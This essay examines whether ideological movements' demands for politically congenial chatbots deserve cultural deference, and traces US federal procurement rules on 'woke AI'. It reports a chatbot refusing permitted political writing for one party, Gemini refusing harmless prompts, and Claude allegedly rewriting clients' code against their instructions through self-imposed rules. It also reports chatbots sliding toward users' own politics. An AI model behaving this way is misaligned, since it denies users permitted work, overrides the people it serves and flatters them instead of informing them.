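# Demands by ideological movements for politically congenial AI: cultural claims or factional interests

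## The complaint about "woke" chatbots and the question it raises

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. Political movements have objected to chatbots' answers about politics since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. American conservatives, who have objected most persistently, call the leading chatbots "woke", meaning that the answers favour progressive positions on matters such as race, sex and religion. They ask the companies, and more recently the government, for models that treat conservative views better. Some want a chatbot that takes no side, while others want congenial AI, a system whose answers agree with or favour their own views. Does a movement's demand for congenial AI deserve the deference that people often give to the customs of a cultural community, or should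 the movement argue for it and put it to a vote like any other political demand?

A typical complaint compares a chatbot's responses to two similar requests from one user. In September 2026 Erica Knight, a conservative publicist, wrote a short post promoting Vice President JD Vance and asked ChatGPT to improve it. According to The Western Journal's *Watch as AI Model Refuses Request to Help JD Vance*, the chatbot offered to make the post neutral and sourced but declined to strengthen a political endorsement. Knight then submitted a similar post about Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, and ChatGPT returned a polished version that called Newsom "a formidable presidential candidate". Knight concluded that the model "favors Newsom and censors JD". The Western Journal is partisan, and a single trial proves little about a system that words its answers differently each time. But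 anyone with an account can repeat the experiment and easily share screenshots of the two responses.

### From the Trump poem to the Gemini images

The best-known early example dates from February 2023, when ChatGPT refused a user's request for a poem about the positive attributes of Donald Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden. The refusal, as quoted in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), cited a rule against "partisan, biased or political" content, while the Biden poem praised "a leader with a heart so true". Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* reported that the original tweet about the refusal had 29 million views. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and since left it, called it "a serious concern". Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, reproduced the disparity in mid-April, but when they tried again in early May, ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem.

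Semafor pointed out that conservatives were making two separate accusations: that OpenAI's staff had deliberately made the chatbot refuse certain subjects, and that they had programmed its other answers to lean left. People at the company told Semafor that it had no rule or training about Trump. But in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), published that same month, OpenAI granted that many of the concerns about biased or objectionable output were valid, and called political biases in its models "bugs, not features".

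Social media companies had faced similar accusations for years. The New Republic's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, an opinion piece hostile to the complaint, traces them from the charge in 2016 that Facebook's curators were suppressing right-leaning stories to Trump's claim in 2018 that Twitter was hiding prominent Republicans. It cites Paul Barrett and Grant Sims of New York University, who concluded in 2021 that no reliable evidence supported the claim of animus against conservatives. That history gives some reason to doubt the newer complaint, but the two cases differ because some chatbot developers have conceded a lean. Meta wrote in April 2025 that all leading models had historically "leaned left" on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training data available on the internet.

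The most famous example behind the complaint is Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024 Google added a feature to Gemini that generated pictures of people, and users soon found that it depicted historical figures with the wrong race. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* lists Nazis, the American Founding Fathers and nineteenth-century US senators among the subjects it got wrong. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that Google had suspended the feature amid accusations, including from Musk, that the company was "woke".

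*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), published the next day by a Google senior vice president, explained the errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the tuning failed to exempt requests where a range was plainly wrong. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. On this account, Google deliberately aimed for variety, so critics had grounds to blame its priorities even if nobody there had intended absurd pictures such as a Black Founding Father.

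Conservative social media companies then built their own chatbots, including Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set conditions on the models that federal agencies buy. According to Brookings, liberals have meanwhile become alarmed by how close technology executives are to the Trump administration, and some observers worry that this closeness will eventually affect the models' answers.

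Complaints in 2026 concern what chatbots do as well as what they say. In November the head of the matchmaking company Keeper accused Claude, Anthropic's model, of silently rewriting the company's code to ignore members' stated skin-tone preferences. In Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, an Anthropic employee denied any sabotage and said such reports looked like "overcaution", in which the model keeps following rules it has made for itself during long tasks. On 1 December Vance told an audience in Alabama that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. In remarks carried by Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), Vance said that the makers of virtually every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk,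 are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics" and will embed that worldview in every answer unless the American people can hold them to account. The president of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that has long monitored the press, called chatbots "the next phase of media bias" in Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots are being weaponized with left-wing media bias*.

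### How a chatbot comes to have political tendencies

According to Vance, developers put their politics into the product. That is technically possible, but a model can also develop a political slant without anyone intending it.

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. It picks up grammar, facts and some of the biases in the text. OpenAI has compared the process to training a dog more than to ordinary programming. Most companies do not publish their collections, but a few developers do, and Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind three such models. They used two other language models to classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 per cent of the documents in the initial training text had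 a detectable political lean. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one.

They then asked the models themselves about 239 policy statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. Across eight policy issues, a model's positions closely tracked those in its training documents, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the models already showed this pattern before any later training. Ceron and colleagues caution that a correlation does not show that changing the text would change the answers, and eight issues are not many. Still, the finding fits what people of quite different politics have supposed. David Rozado, writing for the conservative Manhattan Institute, suspected the influence of news organisations and universities whose staff lean left. When a critic complained that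 Musk's own chatbot, Grok, was nearly as woke as ChatGPT, Musk replied that the internet it had trained on was "overrun with woke nonsense".

Developers then shape how the model answers, in a stage called post-training. In the method that OpenAI described in 2023, human reviewers rate sample answers according to written guidelines, and the model generalises from the ratings to new requests. OpenAI's guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, but a model can still acquire a political lean through the reviewers' own judgement or through a bad generalisation. Semafor suggested that a bad generalisation might explain the missing Trump poem. In its account, reviewers had probably marked down inflammatory text of every kind, and because a great deal of such text surrounds Trump's name, the model may have learned to avoid the name. Post-training data can be lopsided too. In the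 one model family whose post-training data Ceron and colleagues could examine, political documents were rarer than in the initial text, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than four to one.

Post-training can also be used to reverse a model's political leaning deliberately and cheaply. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) first gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation quizzes, 14 of which classed its answers as left-leaning. Rozado then further trained a closely related OpenAI model on 578 hand-picked right-leaning answers, plus machine-made rewordings of the questions. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, gave consistently right-of-centre answers on quizzes it had not trained on. The computing cost less than $300.

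The last layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model before the user writes anything. A company can rewrite these in an afternoon. In July 2025 a new instruction allowed Grok to be "politically incorrect" provided it kept to facts, and its answers on several political questions changed within days, though Brookings thought further training was the more likely cause of its shift to the right that summer. Outsiders can seldom tell which layer is responsible, but they can see that a model's answers depend on how people reach it. Before the 2026 midterm elections, a team led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell asked ChatGPT and Grok to name one candidate to vote for. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the consumer apps at first declined, but the same companies' models picked candidates when the team used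 the access meant for software developers. Grok picked mostly Republicans, and OpenAI's model picked mostly Democrats. So "the chatbot's politics" may refer to dispositions in the model or to the behaviour of a finished product, and a complaint about one may not hold for the other.

### Cultural deference and two other reasons to change a model

Developers already adapt chatbots to the people who use them, and much of this is uncontroversial. Suppose an observant Jewish user whose father has just died asks how to arrange the coming week. A good answer describes shiva, the seven days after the burial in which mourners stay at home and receive visitors. It does not recommend returning to work early as a distraction, though that might be sensible advice for someone else. The answer follows the custom because it is the user's own. This is an example of cultural deference, which means adapting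 an AI system's conduct or judgments to a community's norms because they are that community's norms, without first assessing whether they are correct.

Researchers build something close to this into their definitions. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) count a model as culturally aligned when its responses in culturally sensitive situations match the spread of judgments within the target community, whether or not those judgments are right. They argue for working with communities as well as individuals because people judge many social situations by expectations they share with those around them, which a record of one person's preferences will miss. To decide who belonged to each of the four Asian cultures in their study, they used nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and how people identified themselves, but not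 party membership.

Suppose a user asks whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. The chatbot has inferred from earlier conversations that the user votes Republican, so it argues for lower numbers. For a Democrat, it argues the opposite. This is the same kind of adjustment, but many people who welcome the advice on shiva would object to it. An immigration quota binds people far outside the user's party, and part of the answer depends on evidence that is the same for every reader. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. OpenAI warned in 2023 that taking customisation too far would produce it.

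A faint version of it may already exist. Just before the 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask election questions from their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and then off. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation when memory was on, a very small shift that seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) repeated the test after the vote and found a slightly smaller shift that chance could more easily explain. Both analyses are preliminary.

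When a developer changes a model after a political complaint, the word "bias" can cover three reasons for the change. First, the complaint may be correct. A historian of any party could have objected to Google's pictures of the Founding Fathers, so Google did not need to know who had complained. Second, the complainants may be owed equal treatment. If ChatGPT will polish a post for Newsom, it should polish one for Vance or decline both, whatever one thinks of either man. The third reason, and the only one that is cultural deference, is that the developer may accept that the norm belongs to the complainants and deserves respect because it is theirs, so the model should speak of, for example, marriage or the nation as they do.

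One way to tell which reason a complaint relies on is to ask what would defeat it. A charge of error fails if the answer was accurate, and a charge of unequal treatment fails if the other side meets the same refusals. A claim to deference could survive both findings. It fails only if the group does not really hold the norm, if it is not the kind of group to which anyone owes such respect, or if something weightier stands in the way. Actual complaints tend to mix these reasons. Vance's story about the security system, if accurate, describes a malfunction that a homeowner of any politics would want repaired. His warning that developers will filter what Americans see is closer to a demand for fair treatment. The remark about "extremely secular" developers could support a claim on behalf of religious communities, but Vance also asked whom the machines answer to, which is a question about power.

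An ideological movement is a group of people organised around a shared programme for how society should be run, whether or not they form a party. Examples include American conservatism, environmentalism and libertarianism. A faction, in James Madison's 1787 sense, is a group united by a passion or interest adverse to the rights of others or to the common good. Standing is the weight a claim deserves because of who makes it, as distinct from the merits of what is asked. People appeal to standing when they say that a chatbot should treat a doctrine gently because millions of conservatives hold it, but not when they say that the chatbot has misstated the doctrine.

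There are four competing views about what the movements making these demands are owed. The first is that conservatives are asking only for neutrality and need no special standing. The second is that political communities deserve the same treatment as cultural communities. The third is that the demands are factional interests, which ordinary politics should settle. The fourth is that a single rule should apply to every side. People who hold these views disagree about whether political movements resemble cultures, whether chatbots actually put conservatives at a disadvantage, whether developers could give the same standing to every movement that asked, whether movements want chatbots to be even-handed or to agree with them, and whether the claim changes when a government makes it.

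## The view that the demand is only for neutrality, and the 2025 United States order

Many conservatives who complain about chatbots would reject the comparison with a mourner who follows a religious custom. They ask a company to get facts right and to help both sides on the same terms, not to respect a belief because it is theirs. If that is all they want, they need no special standing, because anyone could ask for it without saying which side they were on. A socialist who caught a chatbot favouring conservatives would have the same complaint and deserve the same remedy.

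Supporters of this view worry that many people rely on a few systems. In early 2025 David Rozado, the creator of RightWingGPT, argued in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, that public debate may narrow if the leading models all lean the same way. Rozado added that users who notice the lean may come to see the models as manipulative. Conservative organisations might then build skewed models of their own, and people would drift towards whichever one matched their views. These harms would follow whichever way the leading models leaned. In Rozado's ideal world AI would be "purely truth-seeking", a standard that favours no party.

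The argument is stronger when the customer is a government. An agency spends taxes paid by people of every party, and a citizen who receives a letter written by a chatbot will read it as the agency's own. Most democracies expect officials to keep party politics out of such letters, so it seems reasonable to expect the same of software that does their work. The demand is also modest, since companies can still sell whatever they like to everyone else. President Trump relied on this distinction between government and private buyers in his order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025. He accepted that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but said it had an obligation not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

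### What the order requires

In Executive Order 14319, Trump gives federal agencies instructions about the large language models they buy. He begins by arguing that models become less accurate when developers build "ideological biases or social agendas" into them. The only ideology he names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or DEI. The phrase usually refers to programmes through which employers and universities try to recruit and keep people from under-represented groups. Trump defines it more broadly, to include both conduct, such as distorting facts about race or sex or discriminating on those grounds, and the "incorporation" of ideas such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

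Trump then gives three examples, without naming a model or a company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures, which matches the Gemini episode of 2024. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for other races. The third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone (refer to them as a sex they do not identify with) even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

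These examples do not support the neutrality view equally well. The historical pictures were inaccurate, and a model that celebrates every race but one treats people unequally. The answer about misgendering is a bad moral judgment, not a factual error. That example persuades because nearly everyone, including most people who think misgendering is wrong, would accept misgendering to prevent a nuclear war. But it gives no guidance on the closer moral questions that divide Americans, which a model cannot settle by checking facts.

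The binding part of the order lets agencies buy only models that developers have built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis, to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such ...". Developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". The exception for prompted judgments is easy to justify, because a press officer who asks for a speech defending the president's tariffs wants a one-sided text and would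 have no use for a balanced one.

The word "intentionally" makes the rule narrower than the order's title suggests. A developer whose model picked up its slant from lopsided training text has not intentionally encoded anything, and Rozado wrote in City Journal that the bias "isn't necessarily deliberate". An agency could therefore follow this part of the order and still buy a model with the slant that conservatives complain about. Defenders can reply that a buyer should hold vendors only to what they control, and that the truth-seeking principle applies to an inaccurate answer whatever its cause. That reply covers errors of fact, but not a model that gets its facts right and still writes more warmly about one party than the other without anyone having intended it.

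Under the order, every new contract must require the vendor to pay the costs of taking the system out of service if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles and had a reasonable time to fix the problem. Those costs could be large if the agency had built its daily work around the model, and the order sets no upper limit. A vendor therefore has a strong reason to care how an official will interpret the word "dogma", but little means of finding out in advance. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so neither a conservative nor a progressive who receives a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot can sue under it. This fits the claim that the order gives no group a special entitlement.

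### From the order to the contracts

Trump left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and purchasing. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He repeated both principles almost word for word but dropped the mention of DEI after "ideological dogmas".

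The memo applies the principles mainly by requiring documentation from vendors. An agency must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, the agency can ask for more, including the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. Vought's example is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics, like the two posts about Vance and Newsom that Erica Knight gave ChatGPT. But the memo does not require models to reach a particular score or agencies to run their own tests. Vought also recognises that neutrality matters more in some uses than in others. A tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents needs to be truthful, but it will rarely have a chance to take a political side.

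Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a mandatory policy for all its contracting officers, including those who buy for the nuclear weapons programme. OMB's memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them where practicable. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), a memorandum from Trump partly filled that gap in June 2026 by barring military and intelligence agencies from using AI to "embed ideological bias", again without naming an ideology.

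The General Services Administration (GSA) had the harder task of writing contract language. It negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, so its standard terms reach a great many vendors. In March 2026 it released a first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft again named DEI as a forbidden ideology, this time spelled out as "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It flatly banned intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, dropping the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see, which had been vendors' main defence. Contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to comply. The government could run its own automated tests at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it had no duty to reveal how the tests worked.

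GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two drafts, found that GSA had removed the reference to DEI but made the duty stricter by requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance, with no allowance for commercial efforts. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes a new list of ways a contractor might embed a political judgment, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and system prompts. The June draft also gave vendors some protection. Jenner & Block explain that the government would have to reveal its tests if it cited biased AI as grounds for acting against a contractor, and that contracting officers would have to cap termination costs in advance. Crowell &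 Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that a contractor would receive written notice and a chance to fix the problem before losing the contract.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told GSA that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" were too unclear for engineers to turn into technical measures. It also saw a contradiction in the draft, which required contractors to detect and reduce bias but seemed to forbid them, under the neutrality principle, from filtering a model's answers. Finally, it objected that companies could not build a product to pass tests they had never seen, especially when they might have to pay for decommissioning if it failed.

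The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that companies that resell or build on other firms' models cannot guarantee the models' neutrality, because they do not train the models and cannot change them. Palantir, a data analysis company that offers other developers' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold such a company responsible for everything a third party's model does. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir had urged GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

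Vendors have an interest in lighter duties, but civil liberties groups that do not sell models also opposed the provision. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other organisations warned that GSA had not explained how developers should implement or measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy". They feared that an administration could use such loose terms to press companies to change their models for political reasons. Because vendors and these groups have different motives but both found the terms undefined, the wording itself is probably at fault.

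GSA issued its final text on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its model prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis, and that it indicates uncertainty. GSA also limited a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25 per cent of the affected order's value. The clause covers fewer contracts than the June draft would have. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies only where the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying.

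GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". It can now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. The government can also still request documents and testing methods connected with the principles that the clause no longer lists. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the clause with "Hallelujah" in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Tillipman thought the changes showed how unworkable the neutrality requirement had been, but noted that GSA's options were limited because Trump's order still stands.

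One day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon moved in the opposite direction. In a memorandum of 20 October, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, reminded purchasing officials that they must comply with the order and with Vought's memo. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that came with the memorandum: a form for deciding which documents to request, standard wording for invitations to bid, and contract terms. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an answer that appears to break the principles. Compliance is a material term of the contract, so the department has grounds to act against a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Officials may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. But the wording is broad, and *DOD's New AI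 Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) argues that officials could apply it unevenly and that it could deter smaller companies from competing for defence contracts.

By the end of October 2026, GSA was asking for reasonable efforts at accuracy, while the Pentagon was writing ideological neutrality into its contracts. Because Pentagon offices buy a lot through GSA, as the Business Software Alliance had noted, a single purchase could be subject to both sets of terms.

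GSA's retreat also does not address much of what conservatives complained about. When ChatGPT polished a post for Newsom but would not strengthen one for Vance, neither response had to contain a false statement. A contractor could make every reasonable effort at factual accuracy and sell a model that behaves this way. An official might catch the difference in a test for bias and suspend the model, but the contractor would have had no stated rule to follow. The government has kept its power to punish political slant after deleting its description of what counts as slant, which should dissatisfy anyone who wants both parties treated equally.

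### What naming DEI does to the claim

Critics of the order see partisanship on its first page. It names one ideology, which belongs to Trump's opponents, and all three of its examples concern models that went too far in that ideology's direction. The order resembles a city council's ban on shop windows displaying "political dogmas such as socialism". A shopkeeper with a libertarian poster would also be breaking that rule, but would probably worry less about a fine than a socialist shopkeeper would.

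Defenders reply that "such as" introduces an example and does not limit the rule. Governments usually write rules after something has gone wrong, and they describe what went wrong. By 2025 the best-known failures did lean left, and Meta had said the same of the leading models in general. The binding words cover dogma of any kind. A vendor that secretly instructed its model to promote Christian nationalism to federal employees would break the order as clearly as one that did the same for critical race theory. Defenders can also point out that Vought's memo and GSA's June draft left out the DEI example, and the prohibition still made sense. That would be hard to explain if the order were a disguised ban on one ideology.

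This answers the complaint about the example well, but the complaint about the definition less well. Some of what Trump lists under DEI, such as distorting facts, is misconduct by almost any standard. But the list also includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are subjects of research, and evidence can support or undermine scholars' claims about them. If an analyst at the Department of Labor asks a model why two groups of workers earn different wages, a truthful answer would cover studies of discrimination as well as differences in occupation, hours and schooling. If "incorporation" of a concept means presenting it as beyond dispute, the order forbids only dogma and allows that answer. If it means using the concept at all, the order forbids part of an accurate answer and conflicts with its own principle of truth-seeking.

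Defenders would choose the narrower meaning, and the duty to acknowledge uncertainty supports them. But in practice a contracting officer has to choose, with a list of suspect ideas from the left and none from the right. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this worry about the wording that GSA kept in October. McSherry told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" and feared that it might become a code for views the government dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had joined EPIC's letter, thought the shorter clause was less open to political abuse than the drafts, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

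Naming DEI therefore does not defeat the claim to neutrality, because the rule as written applies to everyone. But it does make uneven enforcement more likely, by drawing officials' attention to some answers first. If the Pentagon sends its 15-day notices about answers that favor the right as well as those that favor the left, the defenders will have been correct that DEI was only an example.

### Whether a vendor may sell a slanted model that admits its slant

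Suppose a company sells an agency a model with instructions to argue from a conservative standpoint, and publishes those instructions in full. The company has intentionally encoded an ideological judgment but hidden nothing. Part of the order suggests that this complies. Trump told OMB to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by being "transparent about ideological judgments", and listed the system prompt among the things they could disclose. On this reading, the order requires disclosure, so it would allow both Rozado's RightWingGPT and an openly progressive model if they were honestly labelled.

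On a stricter reading, disclosure might excuse the judgments that every developer has to make, such as whether a model should use the pronouns people ask for or decline to say whom to vote for, but not a model built to promote one party. The exception for accessible judgments belongs to the sentence about what developers may encode. The sentence before it, which requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools", has no exception, and neither does the truth-seeking principle. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, since a partisan tool does not become nonpartisan when its maker discloses its bias. Vought could have settled the matter in the memo, but he only repeated both sentences and asked for documents.

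Some defenders would accept a slanted model if the slant were disclosed. A slant that users know about does not deceive them, and they can allow for it as they would with a newspaper's editorial page. It is also much easier for officials to check whether a vendor has published its system prompt than whether its model is neutral. Rozado, who doubted that a neutrality mandate would work, thought a law requiring developers to disclose known biases could win support from both parties. These are sensible arguments for transparency, but they do not support the original position that a government should not buy a tool that takes sides.

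If disclosure is to excuse a slant, it should also appear where the person using the model will read it. The order refers to judgments accessible to "the end user", who may be a clerk or a member of the public. Under the Vought memo, most of the documents go from the vendor to the agency's purchasing office. Vought suggested that agencies might want additional documents for models that serve the public, but these too would go to the agency first. A widow who asks a government chatbot about survivor's benefits will not look for its system prompt.

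GSA's March draft would have settled the argument by omitting the exception, so a vendor could not have defended a deliberate slant by admitting to it. The October clause contains neither the ban nor the exception. The order itself remains ambiguous and still governs what agencies may buy.

### Whether neutrality is clear enough to require

Rozado is the most awkward critic for defenders of the order because he accepts much of their diagnosis. Six months before Trump signed the order, he wrote in City Journal that trying to mandate political neutrality was "inherently fraught", since neutrality has no universal definition and people disagree about what a fair perspective would be. He also predicted that at least half the country would distrust any Trump administration attempt to regulate the politics of AI, and that Elon Musk's ties to the administration would raise suspicions of a conflict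 of interest because Musk's company makes Grok. An academic paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cited in FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025), went further and called true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible".

Defenders can demand neutrality even if perfect neutrality is impossible. No judge is perfectly impartial, but judges still have a duty to be impartial, and people can recognise a biased one. Similarly, a test with paired prompts can expose a model that writes campaign posts for one party but refuses to write them for the other, and people can see what is wrong without a complete theory of neutrality. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA for a duty of "commercially reasonable efforts" and for tests that companies could read beforehand, but did not ask it to abandon the principles. Those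 requests are compatible with a demand for neutrality, and arguably make it easier to meet.

Paired prompts work well when the two requests are mirror images, but many political questions do not come in such pairs. If a user asks whether human activity is warming the planet, an accurate answer will please one party more than the other, and an answer halfway between the parties' positions would fail at truth-seeking. Defenders can say, with some justification, that a true statement is not a dogma, so truth-seeking and neutrality never conflict. But people who reject a finding tend to regard it as their opponents' dogma, and somebody then has to decide whether the model's answer was factual or partisan.

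Under the Pentagon's guidance and GSA's clause, that person is a government official, who serves an elected president with political opponents. In City Journal, Rozado suggested that independent, nonpartisan organisations routinely evaluate models and report their findings. People who say they want only neutrality have good reason to prefer that arrangement, with the questions published in advance, because they could then expect the same test under an administration they had voted against.

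## The view that political communities are owed what cultures are owed

Some complaints about chatbots go beyond a demand for neutrality, which would only require treating conservatives like everyone else. Part of Vance's grievance about "extremely secular" developers is that outsiders are judging a community by standards its members do not share. Religious and ethnic minorities have long said the same of schools and courts, and many people think those institutions should make some allowance for them. If a chatbot should know how a mourner keeps shiva, perhaps it should also know how a conservative thinks about duty or how a socialist thinks about work, and answer accordingly.

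The best case for this view starts with the Canadian philosophers Charles Taylor and Will Kymlicka, who tried to explain why anyone should defer to a culture. They had peoples such as the Québécois and Canada's indigenous nations in mind, so a defender of the view has to show that the philosophers' reasons also apply to a political tradition.

### Recognition and the harm of a demeaning picture

In his 1992 essay *The Politics of Recognition*, Taylor argues that people work out who they are in conversation with parents, friends and teachers, and go on arguing with them in their heads for the rest of their lives. As a result, if a society keeps portraying a group as contemptible, the group's members may come to believe it and hold back even after the outward barriers have fallen. Taylor's examples are women, Black people and colonised peoples. He reports that advocates of recognition for these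 groups see it as "a vital human need" and more than a courtesy.

Much of this applies to political traditions too. A girl in a mining town might come from a family that has belonged to the same union for three generations. The union ran the library and the brass band, and it taught her whom to admire and why nobody crosses a picket line. If she asks a chatbot about her grandparents' socialism and is told it was a form of envy, the answer insults the people who shaped her. A boy from a conservative family has the same grievance if he is told that his parents are merely afraid of change.

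The injury Taylor describes applies less easily to political movements. It depends on people absorbing a demeaning picture of themselves, and a large movement gives its members many flattering ones through its own newspapers, broadcasters and politicians. An adult conservative who receives a contemptuous answer from an AI is more likely to complain publicly than to despise himself. Teenagers and followers of small, unpopular movements may be more vulnerable. But Taylor allowed that people could debate whether the harm was exaggerated even for the groups he discussed.

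Taylor also gives defenders a reply to anyone who thinks neutrality would be enough. He rejects some liberals' view that public institutions are neutral ground where people of every culture can meet, because the separation of politics from religion grew out of Christian history and mainstream Islam does not accept it. Liberalism, he writes, "is also a fighting creed". A defender can say the same of a chatbot that treats faith as a private matter and judges every custom by its effect on individual freedom. Those habits belong to a particular tradition, even if the people who share it do not notice them. But Taylor argues that a liberal society must still forbid incitement to assassination, whatever the culture of those who wanted the novelist Salman Rushdie dead.

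Taylor's account of what cultures can ask for is narrower than defenders of this view need. He argues that people should approach an unfamiliar culture on the presumption that they can learn something valuable from it. He limits this presumption to cultures that have "animated whole societies over some considerable stretch of time", wording he chose to exclude "partial cultural milieux within a society". A defender could argue that socialism and conservatism qualify, since each has shaped whole countries for generations, but a campaign that began ten years ago plainly does not.

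Even for a culture that qualifies, the presumption is only a starting point for study. Nobody has a right to a favorable conclusion, because the conclusion must depend on what the study finds. Taylor adds that praise given on demand is condescending, because the person giving it cannot mean it.

### Culture as the setting for choice

Kymlicka reached a similar conclusion from the needs of individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), he argues that people can run their own lives only if they have meaningful options, and that cultures, which he calls "contexts of choice", supply both the options and their meaning. People's self-respect also depends on how others regard their cultural group. Members of the majority get all this without effort, because the state has to teach in some language and close its offices on some holidays, and it uses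 the majority's. Minorities did not choose their disadvantage, so he concludes that the majority should in fairness share the burden, for example through exemptions, language support or self-government.

The point about unavoidable choices applies well to chatbots. A model that discusses the American tax on inheritances has to choose a name for it, such as the legal name, "estate tax", or its opponents' name, "death tax". The side whose vocabulary becomes the default gains a little in every conversation that uses it, even if nobody at the company meant to help that side.

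The point about options applies only in part to political communities. A political tradition offers its followers ways to live, and the miner's granddaughter could become an organiser like her grandfather. But the cultures Kymlicka has in mind cover nearly the whole of life, including schooling, work, worship and leisure, and few movements do. A conservative who turns socialist may lose friends but keeps the language, the job and most of the surrounding culture, whereas a French speaker in Quebec whose language disappears loses the setting in which all the other choices made sense.

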